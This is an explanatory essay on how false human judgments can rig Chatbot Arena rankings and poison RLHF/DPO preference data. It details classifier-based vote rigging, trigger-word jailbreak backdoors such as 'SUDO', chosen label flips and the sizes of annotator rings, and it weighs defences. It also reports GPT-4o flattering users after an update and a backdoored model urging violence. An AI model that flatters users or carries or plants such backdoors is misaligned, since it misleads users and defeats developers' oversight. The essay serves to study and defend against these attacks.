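*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how people vote on Arena. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models chosen by Arena, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". She can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad. Arena reveals the models' names only after she has voted. A paid reviewer can go straight to the seller's product, but someone who wants to promote a model on Arena has to wait for it to appear and then recognise it.

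Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of contests between two at a time. The formula is the one that links a reward model's scores to people's choices, except that here each AI model has a single rating, R, instead of a score for every answer. On the scale that Arena uses, the chance that voters prefer A to B is:

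P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

A lead of 70 points gives the stronger model about a 60% chance. Arena's software fits all the ratings together, using every vote.

Suppose two models, Alder and Birch, have never been compared directly, but each has been compared with a third model, Cedar, 100 times. Alder won 60 of its comparisons, which puts it about 70 points above Cedar. Birch won 64, which puts it 100 points above Cedar and 30 above Alder. Someone then casts seven false votes for Cedar against Birch. Birch has now won 64 of 107 comparisons, so its lead over Cedar shrinks to 69 points. Alder moves into first place, although none of the new votes involved it.

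### Recognising an anonymous model

Arena's main protection is that voters don't know which models they are judging. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) showed that this protection is weak. Huang and colleagues collected answers from 22 models to the same prompts and trained a simple classifier on the words in them. Because each model has habits of wording, the classifier could tell whether an answer came from a particular model with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models when the prompts were well chosen.

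The researchers then simulated an attack on about 1.7 million past Arena votes, without touching the live site. Their attacker recognised the target model 95% of the time and voted only when it seemed to be present. These are some of the results:

| Change in the ranking | False votes | Conversations started |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd place to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th place to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
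| Rival pushed from 3rd place to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a model by one place usually took fewer than a thousand rigged votes, though pushing down a model that already had 77,509 honest votes took over three thousand. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer votes.

The last column of the table matters more to Arena's defenders. With 129 models in the data, a given model appears in roughly one contest out of 65, so an attacker has to start about 65 conversations for each useful vote. At one minute each, a person would need 750 hours to start 45,000 conversations. An attacker would therefore want to use software, and Arena can look for signs of automation, as review sites first did with bots.

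### Using votes on other models

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can raise a model's ranking by voting in contests that don't include it. A vote between two models affects the ratings of others, so an attacker who can recognise all the models can use nearly every contest. The paper tested this on 1.7 million past votes. With 20,000 false votes, an attacker who used only contests that included the target raised it by about four places on average, while one who used every contest raised it by about ten. The target still rose five or six places when it appeared in none of the new contests.

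Min and colleagues report that an attacker can improve a model's ranking with only hundreds of votes. This figure is not directly comparable with the roughly one thousand in Huang and colleagues' study, because Min and colleagues count every contest in which the attacker takes part. On their measure, the 696 votes that lifted a model from second place to first would be 45,000. If hundreds are enough to move some models, Min and colleagues' attack needs far fewer votes.

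The main test targeted six small models, and in several tests the target started in 92nd place, where models are easier to move than at the top. The simulated attacker also had advantages that a real one would lack, such as knowing which models were answering. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise 25 models and used about 23,000 past votes. The average gain fell to between three and five places, depending on whether the attacker had the full voting records or only the public ratings.

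*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that false votes can also move models near the top, using a different set of just over 100,000 Arena votes. Raising a model by two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes, under 2% of the total. With 10,000, eight of the 55 models could reach the top five, or fifteen with a simpler voting strategy. Arena's complete records are far larger, so the same number of false votes would affect them less.

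Fleisig and colleagues also explain the weakness with a result from the theory of elections. A Bradley-Terry ranking behaves like a Borda count, in which voters rank all the candidates and candidates get more points the higher they are ranked. Voters can help their favourite by pretending to like its strongest rival less than they do, and an election organiser can do little about this except choose another system. Fleisig and colleagues argue that any leaderboard based on Bradley-Terry ratings has the same problem, even if its owners run it honestly.

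### Moving the ranking with honest votes

Fleisig and colleagues describe two ways to distort the ranking even if every vote is sincere. One is for a company to add models that its own model beats easily. Suppose every pair of models meets equally often, so that the Bradley-Terry ranking matches the order of average win rates. Alder beats Birch 40% of the time and Cedar 80%, averaging 60%. Birch beats Alder 60% of the time and Cedar 65%, averaging 62.5%, so Birch is ahead. Adding a copy of Cedar under another name raises Alder's average to 66.7% and Birch's only to 63.3%. In the researchers' tests, adding ten copies of the model that helped most lifted one model from 19th place to fourth, although most gains were between one and seven places. Ordinary users can't add models to Arena, so this method is mainly open to companies that build them.

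The other method is to choose the prompts. If a model is unusually good in one language, its supporters can ask all their questions in that language and vote for whichever answer is better. They don't need to know which models they are judging. This skews the sample of votes, much as an angry video skews a game's reviews by prompting some of its owners to post. Checks on individual votes can't detect this, because ordinary speakers of that language would also ask questions in it and vote for the better answer.

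Companies have also raised their own rankings. In 2025 Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 model on LMArena, where it ranked second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had tuned this version to appeal to voters, and that the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. Meta had labelled the model experimental, but many users assumed they would get the same one. Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company must confirm in writing that a model it shows early is identical to the one it will release.

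*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined two million contests and concluded that Arena had given a few favoured companies far more access to data and private testing than others. Fleisig and colleagues note that people still dispute how serious this was. Private tests can distort a ranking because, when a company tests several equally good versions and releases the one with the best score, that score partly reflects luck. Arena still allows companies to test several versions, but it marks a pre-release score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

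### When two votes decide first place

Rigging is easier when the leading models have similar scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), by researchers at MIT and IBM, found that removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change the winner. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, the leading model, a version of GPT-4, had lost those two votes to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

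An unexpected loss changes an AI model's rating more than an expected win because the Bradley-Terry model adjusts ratings in proportion to how surprising a vote is. If an AI model has a 95% chance of winning, a win raises its rating by 0.05 units and a loss lowers it by 0.95, or 19 times as much.

The result shows that first place on Arena can depend on two votes. It does not measure how easily someone could attack the ranking, because an outsider can't remove votes and the two may have been careless clicks or honest opinions. First place on MT-bench, a smaller collection, changed only after the researchers removed 92 of 3,355 judgments. They attribute this stability to its 80 carefully written questions and its expert annotators. That is encouraging for developers who pay skilled people to compare answers, although experts can also collude.

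### Which defences work

Huang and colleagues reported the weakness to Arena in August 2024 and worked with it on defences. Arena already used Cloudflare's bot protection, limits on how fast one user could act, and software to spot malicious users, and it discarded votes where an answer revealed the model's name. After the research, it began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots.

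These measures work by making an attack more expensive. The researchers estimated that an attacker facing no defences would pay about $440, nearly all of it to build the classifier. If Arena refused to count repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new prompt and a new classifier for each conversation, at about $2.20 each. At that price, the 45,000 conversations that took a model from second place to first would cost about $99,000. However, a company promoting its own model, which has the strongest motive to rig the vote, may avoid most of this expense because it can recognise the model's answers in other ways, such as by checking them against its own records.

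Both teams also tested a detector that compares a user's votes with ordinary users' choices. It catches someone who promotes one model and votes at random on the rest, but not an attacker who copies the public ranking when voting on other models. Huang and colleagues suggested publishing slightly altered ratings, so that anyone who copied them would stand out. Larger alterations would catch more cheats but make Arena's leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

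Min and colleagues found the same weakness with their own attack. When their attacker cast ordinary votes about a fifth of the time, the share of cheating that the detector caught fell to 20%, while the gain in ranking fell by less than 15%. This is camouflage, and it was cheap. They tested two more defences:

- One suspended users who gave the same verdict 100 times in a row. It removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who always abstained when the target was absent, but an attacker can avoid it by varying the votes.
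- The other discarded any vote that contradicted a strong expectation, for example when a model with more than a 70% chance of winning lost. This works even if the attacker has many accounts, but the target still rose by six or seven places.

Discarding surprising votes also has a drawback that the simulation doesn't measure. When a model really has become worse, the early evidence is surprising losses, so a filter that ignored them would keep the old ranking in place, much as Steam's additional reviews hid bad news about games.

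*Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) calculates how much cheating a claim about the ranking could survive. If one model leads another by 100 votes, the lead survives 99 forged votes but only 49 flipped ones, because each flipped vote takes one from the leader and gives one to the rival. Claims about what voters prefer in general, beyond the votes already cast, tolerate somewhat less cheating. For one pair of models in a set of 1.8 million Arena votes, the limits were 10% and 12% lower. The method doesn't find false votes, but readers can trust a lead that would survive 5,000 of them more than one that would survive 50.

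None of these defences works well against hired voters. Huang and colleagues concede that a rich attacker could hire many users to vote from their own accounts, and that this would be almost impossible to prevent. Facebook groups already supply Amazon reviewers, so such recruitment is practical, although an Arena recruiter would have to teach people to recognise a model's style or give them software that could.

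### Money on the ranking

In a note included in Huang and colleagues' paper, Arena said it was "not aware of any attempts" to manipulate the leaderboard. Arena's current policy explains how it samples and lists models but not how it defends against false votes. No confirmed case of rigging appears to be public.

At least one person has claimed to have rigged a vote. Posting anonymously on an online forum, they said they had used a script to push up a model's ranking and had won more than $10,000 by betting on the result. Arena answered that its protections would have stopped a simple script. Readers complained that Arena had not said whether it had found and blocked these votes, and the post later came down. Without the voting records, outsiders can't tell whether the poster moved the ranking, made a lucky bet or invented the story.

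On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and several have depended on Arena. One paid according to which company owned the model with the highest Arena score at noon, New York time, on 31 August 2025. Struct's *will google have the top ai model on august 31* reproduces its rules, and Struct records about $2 million of trading by 3,554 traders. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* put trading in the market for November 2026 at about $1.95 million across two sites.

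Trading volume counts the same money each time it changes hands, so the most a cheat could win is much less than this. But a bettor has an easier task than a company that wants lasting publicity, because the ranking only has to be wrong when the contract settles. Someone who bet against Google when DeFi Rate reported its chance as 97.25% stood to multiply the stake about 36 times. To win by cheating, they would have had to lift another company's model above every Google model, including three near the top. Traders on the other side would also have had reason to watch for fraud, or to commit it themselves.

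Someone may already have tried this kind of manipulation in a prediction market. a16z crypto's *What to do when prediction markets fail* describes a contract on control of territory in Ukraine that was settled using a particular online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the outcome. The venture capital firm behind a16z crypto has invested in Arena.

Companies have more at stake than bettors, since buyers and investors look at the leaderboard. Arena's own value also depends on it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that Arena raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Its annualised revenue reached $100 million in June. It sells detailed evaluations based on its users' votes to AI companies and other businesses, so its customers include companies that it ranks. This creates a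 potential conflict of interest, though a leaderboard that nobody believed would be of little use to Arena or its customers.

### From a false vote to a changed model

A rigged ranking can lead a business to buy a worse model or a bettor to lose money, but it doesn't change how the models answer. Arena can correct the ranking by removing the false votes and recalculating the ratings. That method can't repair a model trained on false judgments, because they have changed the model itself.

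Rigged votes could distort training data as well as rankings. Arena says it shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models, "to help them improve their models", and it has published large sets of votes that anyone can download. It does not say whether companies train on the votes. If a company did, a group that voted together only to raise one model's ranking would also have trained the company's next model to imitate that model.

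A chatbot's thumbs-up button is a more direct route into training. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update within days. In early May, it said it had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that such ratings can favour more agreeable answers, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off.

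Nobody attacked ChatGPT in this episode, and OpenAI didn't say how much of the change came from the ratings alone. But the company itself said that it used ratings from a public button to help train a model with hundreds of millions of users, and the episode shows that its tests could miss the harm. In some ways a dishonest user has an easier job here than on Arena, because she knows which model is answering and can choose a topic and return to it as often as she likes.

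*LLM Hypnosis*, the 2025 study of thumbs-up data, tested what one such user could do. An attacker can only rate what the model has already written, and a model seldom produces the attacker's falsehood unprompted. The researchers therefore prompted the model to choose at random between a harmless answer and a planted one, then rated the planted answer up or the harmless answer down. After further training on these ratings, the model was more likely to produce the planted material even for users whose prompts were innocent. The researchers used this method to teach the model invented facts, insecure coding habits and false financial news.

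The researchers ran the training themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack would get past a commercial developer's filters. The attacker's prompts would look odd to anyone who read them beside the ratings. A real attacker would also get little feedback, because someone who presses a chatbot's thumbs-up button never learns whether the developer used the rating. On Arena, by contrast, the ranking is public and changes as votes come in.

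## How few false ratings can change a model trained on them?

In experiments where researchers deliberately corrupted preference data and trained models on it, the share of false comparisons needed to change a model ranged from 0.5% to about 25%. The share depends mostly on what the attacker controls, and an older problem with recommender systems helps explain why.

### The first ratings used as training data

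A recommender system, the software that suggests films or products, learns from ratings, whereas a shop's star average only adds them up. A common method, collaborative filtering, predicts what someone will think of a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. In 2004, the computer scientists Shyong Lam and John Riedl examined the effects of shilling attacks, in which an attacker adds false users to such a system.

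*Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020) divides a false user's ratings into parts. The target item gets the rating the attacker wants to spread. Selected items, which are the same in every false profile, determine the attack's characteristics. Filler items, sampled from those real users have rated, make the profile harder to detect, much as review buyers hide paid reviews among ordinary ones. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) also describes a segment attack, which imitates the taste of a chosen group. For example, someone promoting a new horror film would also give top marks to famous horror films, so that the system treats the false users as horror fans.

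A few false profiles can be enough to change a prediction because the system bases each prediction on only a few users. Suppose a site has 100,000 users and predicts a rating by averaging the ratings of the 20 most similar users who have rated the film. The 20 users most similar to a horror fan all gave a new film three stars. If ten false profiles that gave it five stars resemble her more closely than ten of those users do, they replace those ten in the average, and the prediction rises from three stars to four. The false profiles make up 0.01% of the site's users but half of those whose ratings are averaged.

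*Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (Huang, 2023) reports promising results from an attack that uses only one false profile. The method chooses that profile's ratings by studying the site's network of users and items, which an outsider may not have. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) argues that attackers need only past ratings, which users' public pages typically show. But *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls the existing methods "still far from practical" and presents one that needs little information about the target.

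Detection developed much as it did on review sites. Early attackers built profiles by simple rules, and researchers looked for the traces those rules left. *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) compares how a user rates with how ratings are spread across items. Attackers then began to generate profiles with machine learning. Wang and Du (2025), in *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles*, report strong attacks that evade detection even when the system uses information beyond the ratings. They tested the attacks on benchmark data, so the results show little about how the attacks would fare against a company that monitors sign-ins and devices.

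A reward model learns one way of scoring answers for everybody, so it has no small group of neighbours for an attacker to dominate. The attacker can instead create a similarly small target by choosing a backdoor trigger, a secret word that honest annotators never use in their prompts. Every judgment about prompts containing that word then comes from the attacker. To change the model's answers to ordinary prompts, an attacker has to outweigh all the honest annotators who judged similar ones.

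### Flippers and writers

The experiments on language models involve two kinds of attacker. A flipper can change only which answer is recorded as preferred, while a writer also supplies the prompt, the answers or both. Most annotators who rate ready-made comparisons could only be flippers, but some projects also ask annotators to write prompts. In the widely used preference data that Anthropic released in 2022, the same person chose the prompt and ranked the two answers.

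### What writers have achieved

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a hypothetical annotator who writes harmful requests, adds "SUDO" to the end of each, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The aim is a model that behaves safely until someone types the secret word, then complies with any harmful request. The researchers simulated this attack on about 42,500 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, using versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

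Without false data, the smaller version of the reward model agreed with the annotators on 73% of test comparisons, whether or not the prompt included the trigger. With 212 false comparisons in its training data, 0.5% of the total, it still agreed with them on 74.5% of comparisons with ordinary prompts. On prompts with the trigger, agreement fell to 42.5%, so the model preferred the harmful answer more often than not. A developer who tested it only on ordinary prompts would not have noticed the problem.

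The finished model was much harder to corrupt, with the backdoor appearing there only when about 5% of the comparisons were false, ten times the earlier share. Running the reinforcement learning stage twice lowered the share to 3%, though it gave a weaker backdoor. Limiting the attack to one subject, such as murder, also lowered it to 3%. Rando and Tramèr point out that the attacker can't control what the main model writes during reinforcement learning. They also suspect that the procedure tolerates false labels because it already has to handle honest annotators who often disagree.

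Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tried the same kind of backdoor on DPO, the training method that skips the reward model. They used the same comparisons and three models with 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma). They needed to corrupt 4% to 5% of the comparisons when they picked them at random, much as before, but reported success with 0.5% when they picked them carefully.

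To choose which comparisons to corrupt, they trained a model on the clean data. They then ranked all the comparisons by how strongly that model favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one, and corrupted those at the top, because reversing these preferences does the most damage.

The 0.5% figure is close to the lower limit of what works. The researchers had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers from 1 to 5. Corrupting a chosen 0.5% of the comparisons produced a score of 2.09 after two passes through the data, compared with 1.99 for a random 0.5%. After five passes, the scores were 3.42 and 2.26. Corrupting a chosen 4% produced a score of 4.18 after two passes. Corrupting 0.5% barely affected Mistral, but corrupting 1% had a strong effect. The best comparisons to corrupt depended on the model. Llama 2's list had almost nothing in common with the others, and only 22% of the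 top 0.5% matched between Mistral and Gemma. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train may therefore corrupt the wrong comparisons.

Other writers supply the answers. The attacker in *PoisonBench* (2024) changes a small part of the data so that the preferred answers contain some unwanted feature, and can use a commercial model such as GPT-4 to write them. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, summarise its findings. Some of the attacks made models mention a chosen brand or politician, while others made them less helpful or more toxic when a trigger appeared. Models often reacted to variations of the trigger that they had never seen in training. The effect was also log-linear in the share of false data, which in the usual sense means:

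effect = a + b × log(share)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the attack. Under this rule, raising the share of false comparisons from 0.1% to 1% adds as much to the attack's effect as raising it from 1% to 10%, so the first few false comparisons each do more damage than later ones.

The rule can't keep holding as the share shrinks, and other experiments found a lower limit. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attacker adds invented comparisons that praise or disparage a chosen name, which is what the money-transfer company PennyHeron would want. Every attack failed when the reward model's preference for the planted answers was too weak. It was also generally easier to make a model praise the chosen name than disparage it, so PennyHeron would do better to promote itself than to attack a rival.

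Researchers disagree about whether the reinforcement learning stage protects a model. Rando and Tramèr found that it absorbed most of the attack. Duan and colleagues, who worked with image generators, found that it magnified a slight skew in the reward model, because each round of training rewarded the planted concept again. In *Best-of-Venom*, the link between a corrupted reward model and the finished model's answers also grew stronger with each round. The results probably differ because training can reward only what the model produces. A chatbot occasionally mentions a brand, so training can reward those mentions, but a chatbot that already refuses harmful requests seldom produces a harmful answer to reward.

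### What flippers have achieved

An attacker who flips labels can use only the comparisons already in the dataset, and each flip has a limited effect. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) calculates that effect for a simplified form of DPO. A label pushes the model in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite choice, as a vote does with Arena's ratings. If the model gives answer A a 70% chance of being preferred, a label for A pushes with a strength of 0.3 and a label for B pushes the other way with a strength of 0.7. Flipping the label changes the total push by 1, whatever the percentage.

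Every flip is therefore worth the same fixed amount, multiplied by how much the two answers differ, whatever the model currently believes. An attacker with a particular result in mind has to find a set of flips that add up to the required push. This gives a minimum:

flips needed ≥ required push / largest push from one flip

Yang and colleagues also worked out conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. Their tests on real data were small, changing 7 of 50 comparisons (14%) from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset in one test and 10 of 401 (2.5%) in another. They chose the flips first and then set the attacker's target as whatever those flips would produce. The tests therefore show that an algorithm can find the right flips when they exist, but not that seven flips could give an attacker any result she wanted.

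Experiments on full language models are more informative. *RLHFPoison* (2023) introduced RankPoison, an attack that selects the most useful labels to flip in a preference dataset. The goal was to make the model more expensive to run by getting it to write longer answers, without otherwise harming its behaviour. RankPoison worked much better than flipping labels at random.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, from November 2025, used the same attack as a starting point. It flipped 5% of the labels in two public datasets of 73,907 and 160,800 comparisons, then applied DPO to Phi-3.5-mini and the two sizes of Llama 2 that Rando and Tramèr used. The models' answers became 25% to 163% longer.

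An attacker can also look for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. The last stage of a reward model describes each answer with a few thousand numbers. When a dataset has many more comparisons than that, different sets of flips can push the model to nearly the same place, and the attacker can choose the smallest set. In tests, this reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13% on the smaller dataset and 20% to 30% on the larger one. In the best case, the share of false ratings fell from 5% to about 3.5%, but the attack also became weaker, making answers 27% longer instead of 55%. On a third dataset of only 3,820 comparisons, the method didn't reduce the number of flips.

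Length is probably an easy target because honest annotators don't consistently object to it. Making a model generally harmful is harder. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried this by flipping labels without adding a trigger, and had to flip about 25% of them even when they chose the most influential comparisons. Flipping labels at random took 50% to do the same damage. They called such an attack impractical.

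Someone who chooses more precisely which ratings to flip can still damage a reward model by flipping very few. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons, starting from the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, and found 32 features connected with safety. They ranked the comparisons by how much safer the preferred answer scored on these features than the rejected one, and flipped the preferences in the top-ranked comparisons.

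| Labels flipped | Safety score, 1 billion parameters | Safety score, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| 0.5%, at random | 93.2 | 94.7 |
| 0.5%, chosen | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| 5%, at random | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| 5%, chosen | 71.8 | 75.1 |

If the score is the percentage of test comparisons that the reward model gets right, flipping about 500 deliberately selected labels more than doubled its errors. Random flips had almost no effect, even at 5%. The selected flips hardly changed the model's scores on ordinary conversation, so a general test would not have revealed the problem. But the experiment tested only the reward model, which is where Rando and Tramèr's attack also looked strongest.

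### From a share of the data to a ring of people

These percentages mean little until they are turned into people. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons, each labelled once, from 1,000 annotators who do 100 each. Then 0.5% of the data is 500 labels. Five people who falsify everything could supply them, or 20 people who falsify one label in four and answer honestly otherwise. In general:

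size of ring = share needed × number of annotators / fraction each member falsifies

Here is what the experiments' shares would mean for this developer.

| Attack | Attacker | False share | Ring that falsifies everything | Ring that falsifies one in four | Chosen from the whole dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a reward model | Writer | 0.5% | 5 | 20 | No |
| Backdoor in the finished model, through a reward model | Writer | 5% | 50 | 200 | No |
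| Backdoor through DPO, random comparisons | Writer | 4–5% | 40–50 | 160–200 | No |
| Backdoor through DPO, best comparisons | Writer | 0.5% | 5 | 20 | Yes |
| Less safe reward model | Flipper | 0.5% | 5 | 20 | Yes |
| Longer answers | Flipper | 5% | 50 | 200 | Yes |
| General harmfulness through DPO | Flipper | 25% | 250 | 1,000 | Yes |

The last column matters most for a flipper. In the experiments marked "yes", the researchers searched all the comparisons and corrupted the best ones, but an annotator sees only the tasks she receives. If the 500 most useful comparisons are scattered at random among 100,000, five annotators will see two or three of them, and twenty annotators with 2,000 tasks between them will see about ten. The twenty could flip the most useful quarter of their own tasks, but those would be far less useful than the best 500 in the whole dataset. Their effect would fall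 between the "chosen" and "random" rows of the safety table, and the random rows show almost no damage. The small rings in the table therefore underestimate how many flippers an attack would need, unless someone with access to the whole dataset changes the labels.

Annotators who write their own prompts don't have to wait for a suitable task, so each of 50 ring members can put the trigger in all 100 of her prompts. Rando and Tramèr note that a developer could have one person write the prompt and another choose the answer, though Anthropic's team didn't try this because a single annotator gave good results. If five ring members wrote 500 prompts between them under that arrangement, fellow members would judge only about two, and honest annotators would judge the rest.

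Collecting more labels per comparison also means a ring needs more members. If three random annotators judge every comparison and the developer keeps the majority's choice, a ring has to supply at least two of the three labels to control the result. Controlling 0.5% of the results would take about 41 members who falsify every label, instead of five. The developer would pay three times as much for labels. If it kept all three labels as separate training examples, five people could again supply 0.5% of them.

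### How far the results reach

The experiments used small, mostly old models. Apart from *PoisonBench*, which covered a wider range, the language-model experiments with stated model sizes used at most 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr's models were also poor chatbots. When asked whether to run over a person who wouldn't move out of the road, their clean models replied "Sorry, what?". One heavily corrupted model replied with only dots, and with the trigger it replied "Run them over!". No company would release these models, and a backdoor might behave differently in a model good enough to release.

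The attackers also had the training data, and in several cases they trained copies of the target model to decide what to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the same prompts when it trained the main model. If the developer used new prompts, the trigger might never appear, in which case the reward model's hidden preference would have no effect. But their attack needed no knowledge of the model, and a filter couldn't simply remove harmful requests, because they are normal in safety data.

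Later training might also undo the damage, but the best-known example is weaker evidence of this than it seems. Clean preference training stopped Duan and colleagues' image generator from drawing Donald Trump as the joker, but the training prompts were themselves about jokers, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no reason to include it. Abbas and colleagues report that Zhang and others (2025) found that false text making up 0.1% of a model's earliest training data could still affect its behaviour after later safety training. That attack came before the preference stage, so it shows that hidden behaviour can survive later training, but not how long a backdoor planted by annotators would last.

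Evidence on model size is mixed, though none of the findings here suggest that larger models are safer. Rando and Tramèr found that the share of false ratings needed was the same for models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden behaviour more easily than one with 1.5 billion. In their own experiments, which corrupted example answers rather than preferences, a 3-billion-parameter model was also more strongly affected than one with 1 billion.

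A larger dataset is harder to poison if an attacker needs a fixed share of the comparisons, but not if a fixed number is enough. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an attacker who adds false comparisons must add them in proportion to the size of the original dataset. That makes sense for an attack on the model's general behaviour, since more honest labels counteract the false ones. It is less convincing for a backdoor, because hiring more honest annotators adds no comparisons that contain the trigger.

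OpenAI can have ten thousand contractors on one project. If each labelled 100 comparisons, there would be a million. If planting a backdoor in the finished model took false labels on 5% of comparisons, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, an attacker would need 500 contractors who falsify everything. If it instead took only the same number of false comparisons as in their experiment, about 2,100, the attacker would need 21 contractors. Planting the same backdoor in preference datasets of 40,000 and 4 million comparisons would show which estimate is closer.

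## Where does the comparison between public ratings and AI annotation break down?

An attacker who needed 21 or 500 dishonest contractors would first have to get them hired, whereas Metacritic voters and Wikipedia editors don't need to be hired. That makes preference data harder to attack than a public score, but several other differences make it easier.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators, testers and users as an "electorate" whose members may have reasons to steer the model. It compares them with people who rewrite posts to get past a content filter, who also adapt to a system that learns from what they do. The comparison helps explain why annotators might cheat, but whether they could succeed depends more on who hires them, who assigns the work and who keeps the records.

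| Difference | Reviews | Wikipedia | Paid preference annotation | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone with an account, sometimes after a purchase | Anyone | People whom a contractor has hired | Developer |
| Who chooses the item | The reviewer | The editor | Usually the platform | Developer |
| Who holds the records | The site, though the public sees some | The public sees nearly every edit | The developer and its contractors | Developer |
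| When checks happen | Partly before posting, often weeks after | Mostly after the edit appears | Before training, if the developer chooses | Developer |
| What a cheat sees of the result | Ratings and sales rank within days | The changed article at once | Nothing until a model comes out | Developer |
| Who pays for cheating | Many sellers, at known prices | Companies, public figures and states | No known buyers | Developer |
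| Judgments per item | Often dozens | Everyone who watches the page | Sometimes only one | Attacker |
| Outside inspection | Partial | Extensive | Almost none | Attacker |
| Who complains | Buyers of bad products | Readers and other editors | Few people, since users can't see the cause | Attacker |
| Who meets the false judgment | Shoppers looking at that product | Readers of that article | Potentially every user of the model | Attacker |
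| What has to change visibly | The average | The text | With a backdoor, nothing in ordinary use | Attacker |
| When the harm appears | During the campaign | When the edit appears | After training, perhaps months later | Attacker |

Some preference data is itself made from public ratings. *Best-of-Venom* used a public dataset with 349,000 training comparisons derived from an online community's up-votes and down-votes. Anyone in such a community can vote, and if one planted vote attracts others, as Muchnik, Aral and Taylor found on a news site, the resulting error ends up in the training data.

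### What helps the developer

It is "extremely easy" to join a community like Wikipedia compared with a firm, according to *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022). Wikipedia can't simply tighten its entry rules, the study explains, because strict quality control tends to slow a community's growth, as newcomers are sensitive to criticism of their well-meant early work. An annotation company can be choosier. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, and Bianet reports that an AI avatar interviews candidates on video and assesses their answers and speech. But companies also hire in a hurry. Bianet spoke to a worker whose project tripled its workforce not long after she joined.

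Assigned tasks are a second obstacle. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), a study of how well people judge AI answers, shows how strict the assignment can be. For one part of the study, the researchers hired 45 people through the freelance site Upwork and kept 35. They assigned problems at random, never gave anyone the same problem twice, and did not reveal which model had written an answer.

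Random assignment makes it harder for annotators to coordinate than for reviewers, who choose what they rate. Ten people promoting a kettle with 50 honest reviews can all review it and supply a sixth of its ratings. If the same ten work among 1,000 annotators and a developer gives each comparison to three people at random, two or more of them will be assigned the same comparison only about 27 times in every 100,000. This protection is weaker when annotators supply the prompts. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a project in which evaluators could talk to a model about anything they liked, so a malicious evaluator could have added poisoned examples.

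Annotation companies may also know more about their workers than Amazon knows about its reviewers. After hackers broke into Mercor's systems in 2026, contractors filed at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The contractors allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers, and that Mercor had monitored those computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

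If contractors hold such records, they could use them to find a ring, but privacy law may limit what they can collect. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries on 27 October about tracking and biometric checks at Outlier, an annotation platform owned by Scale AI. Scale rejected the allegations the next day, and regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

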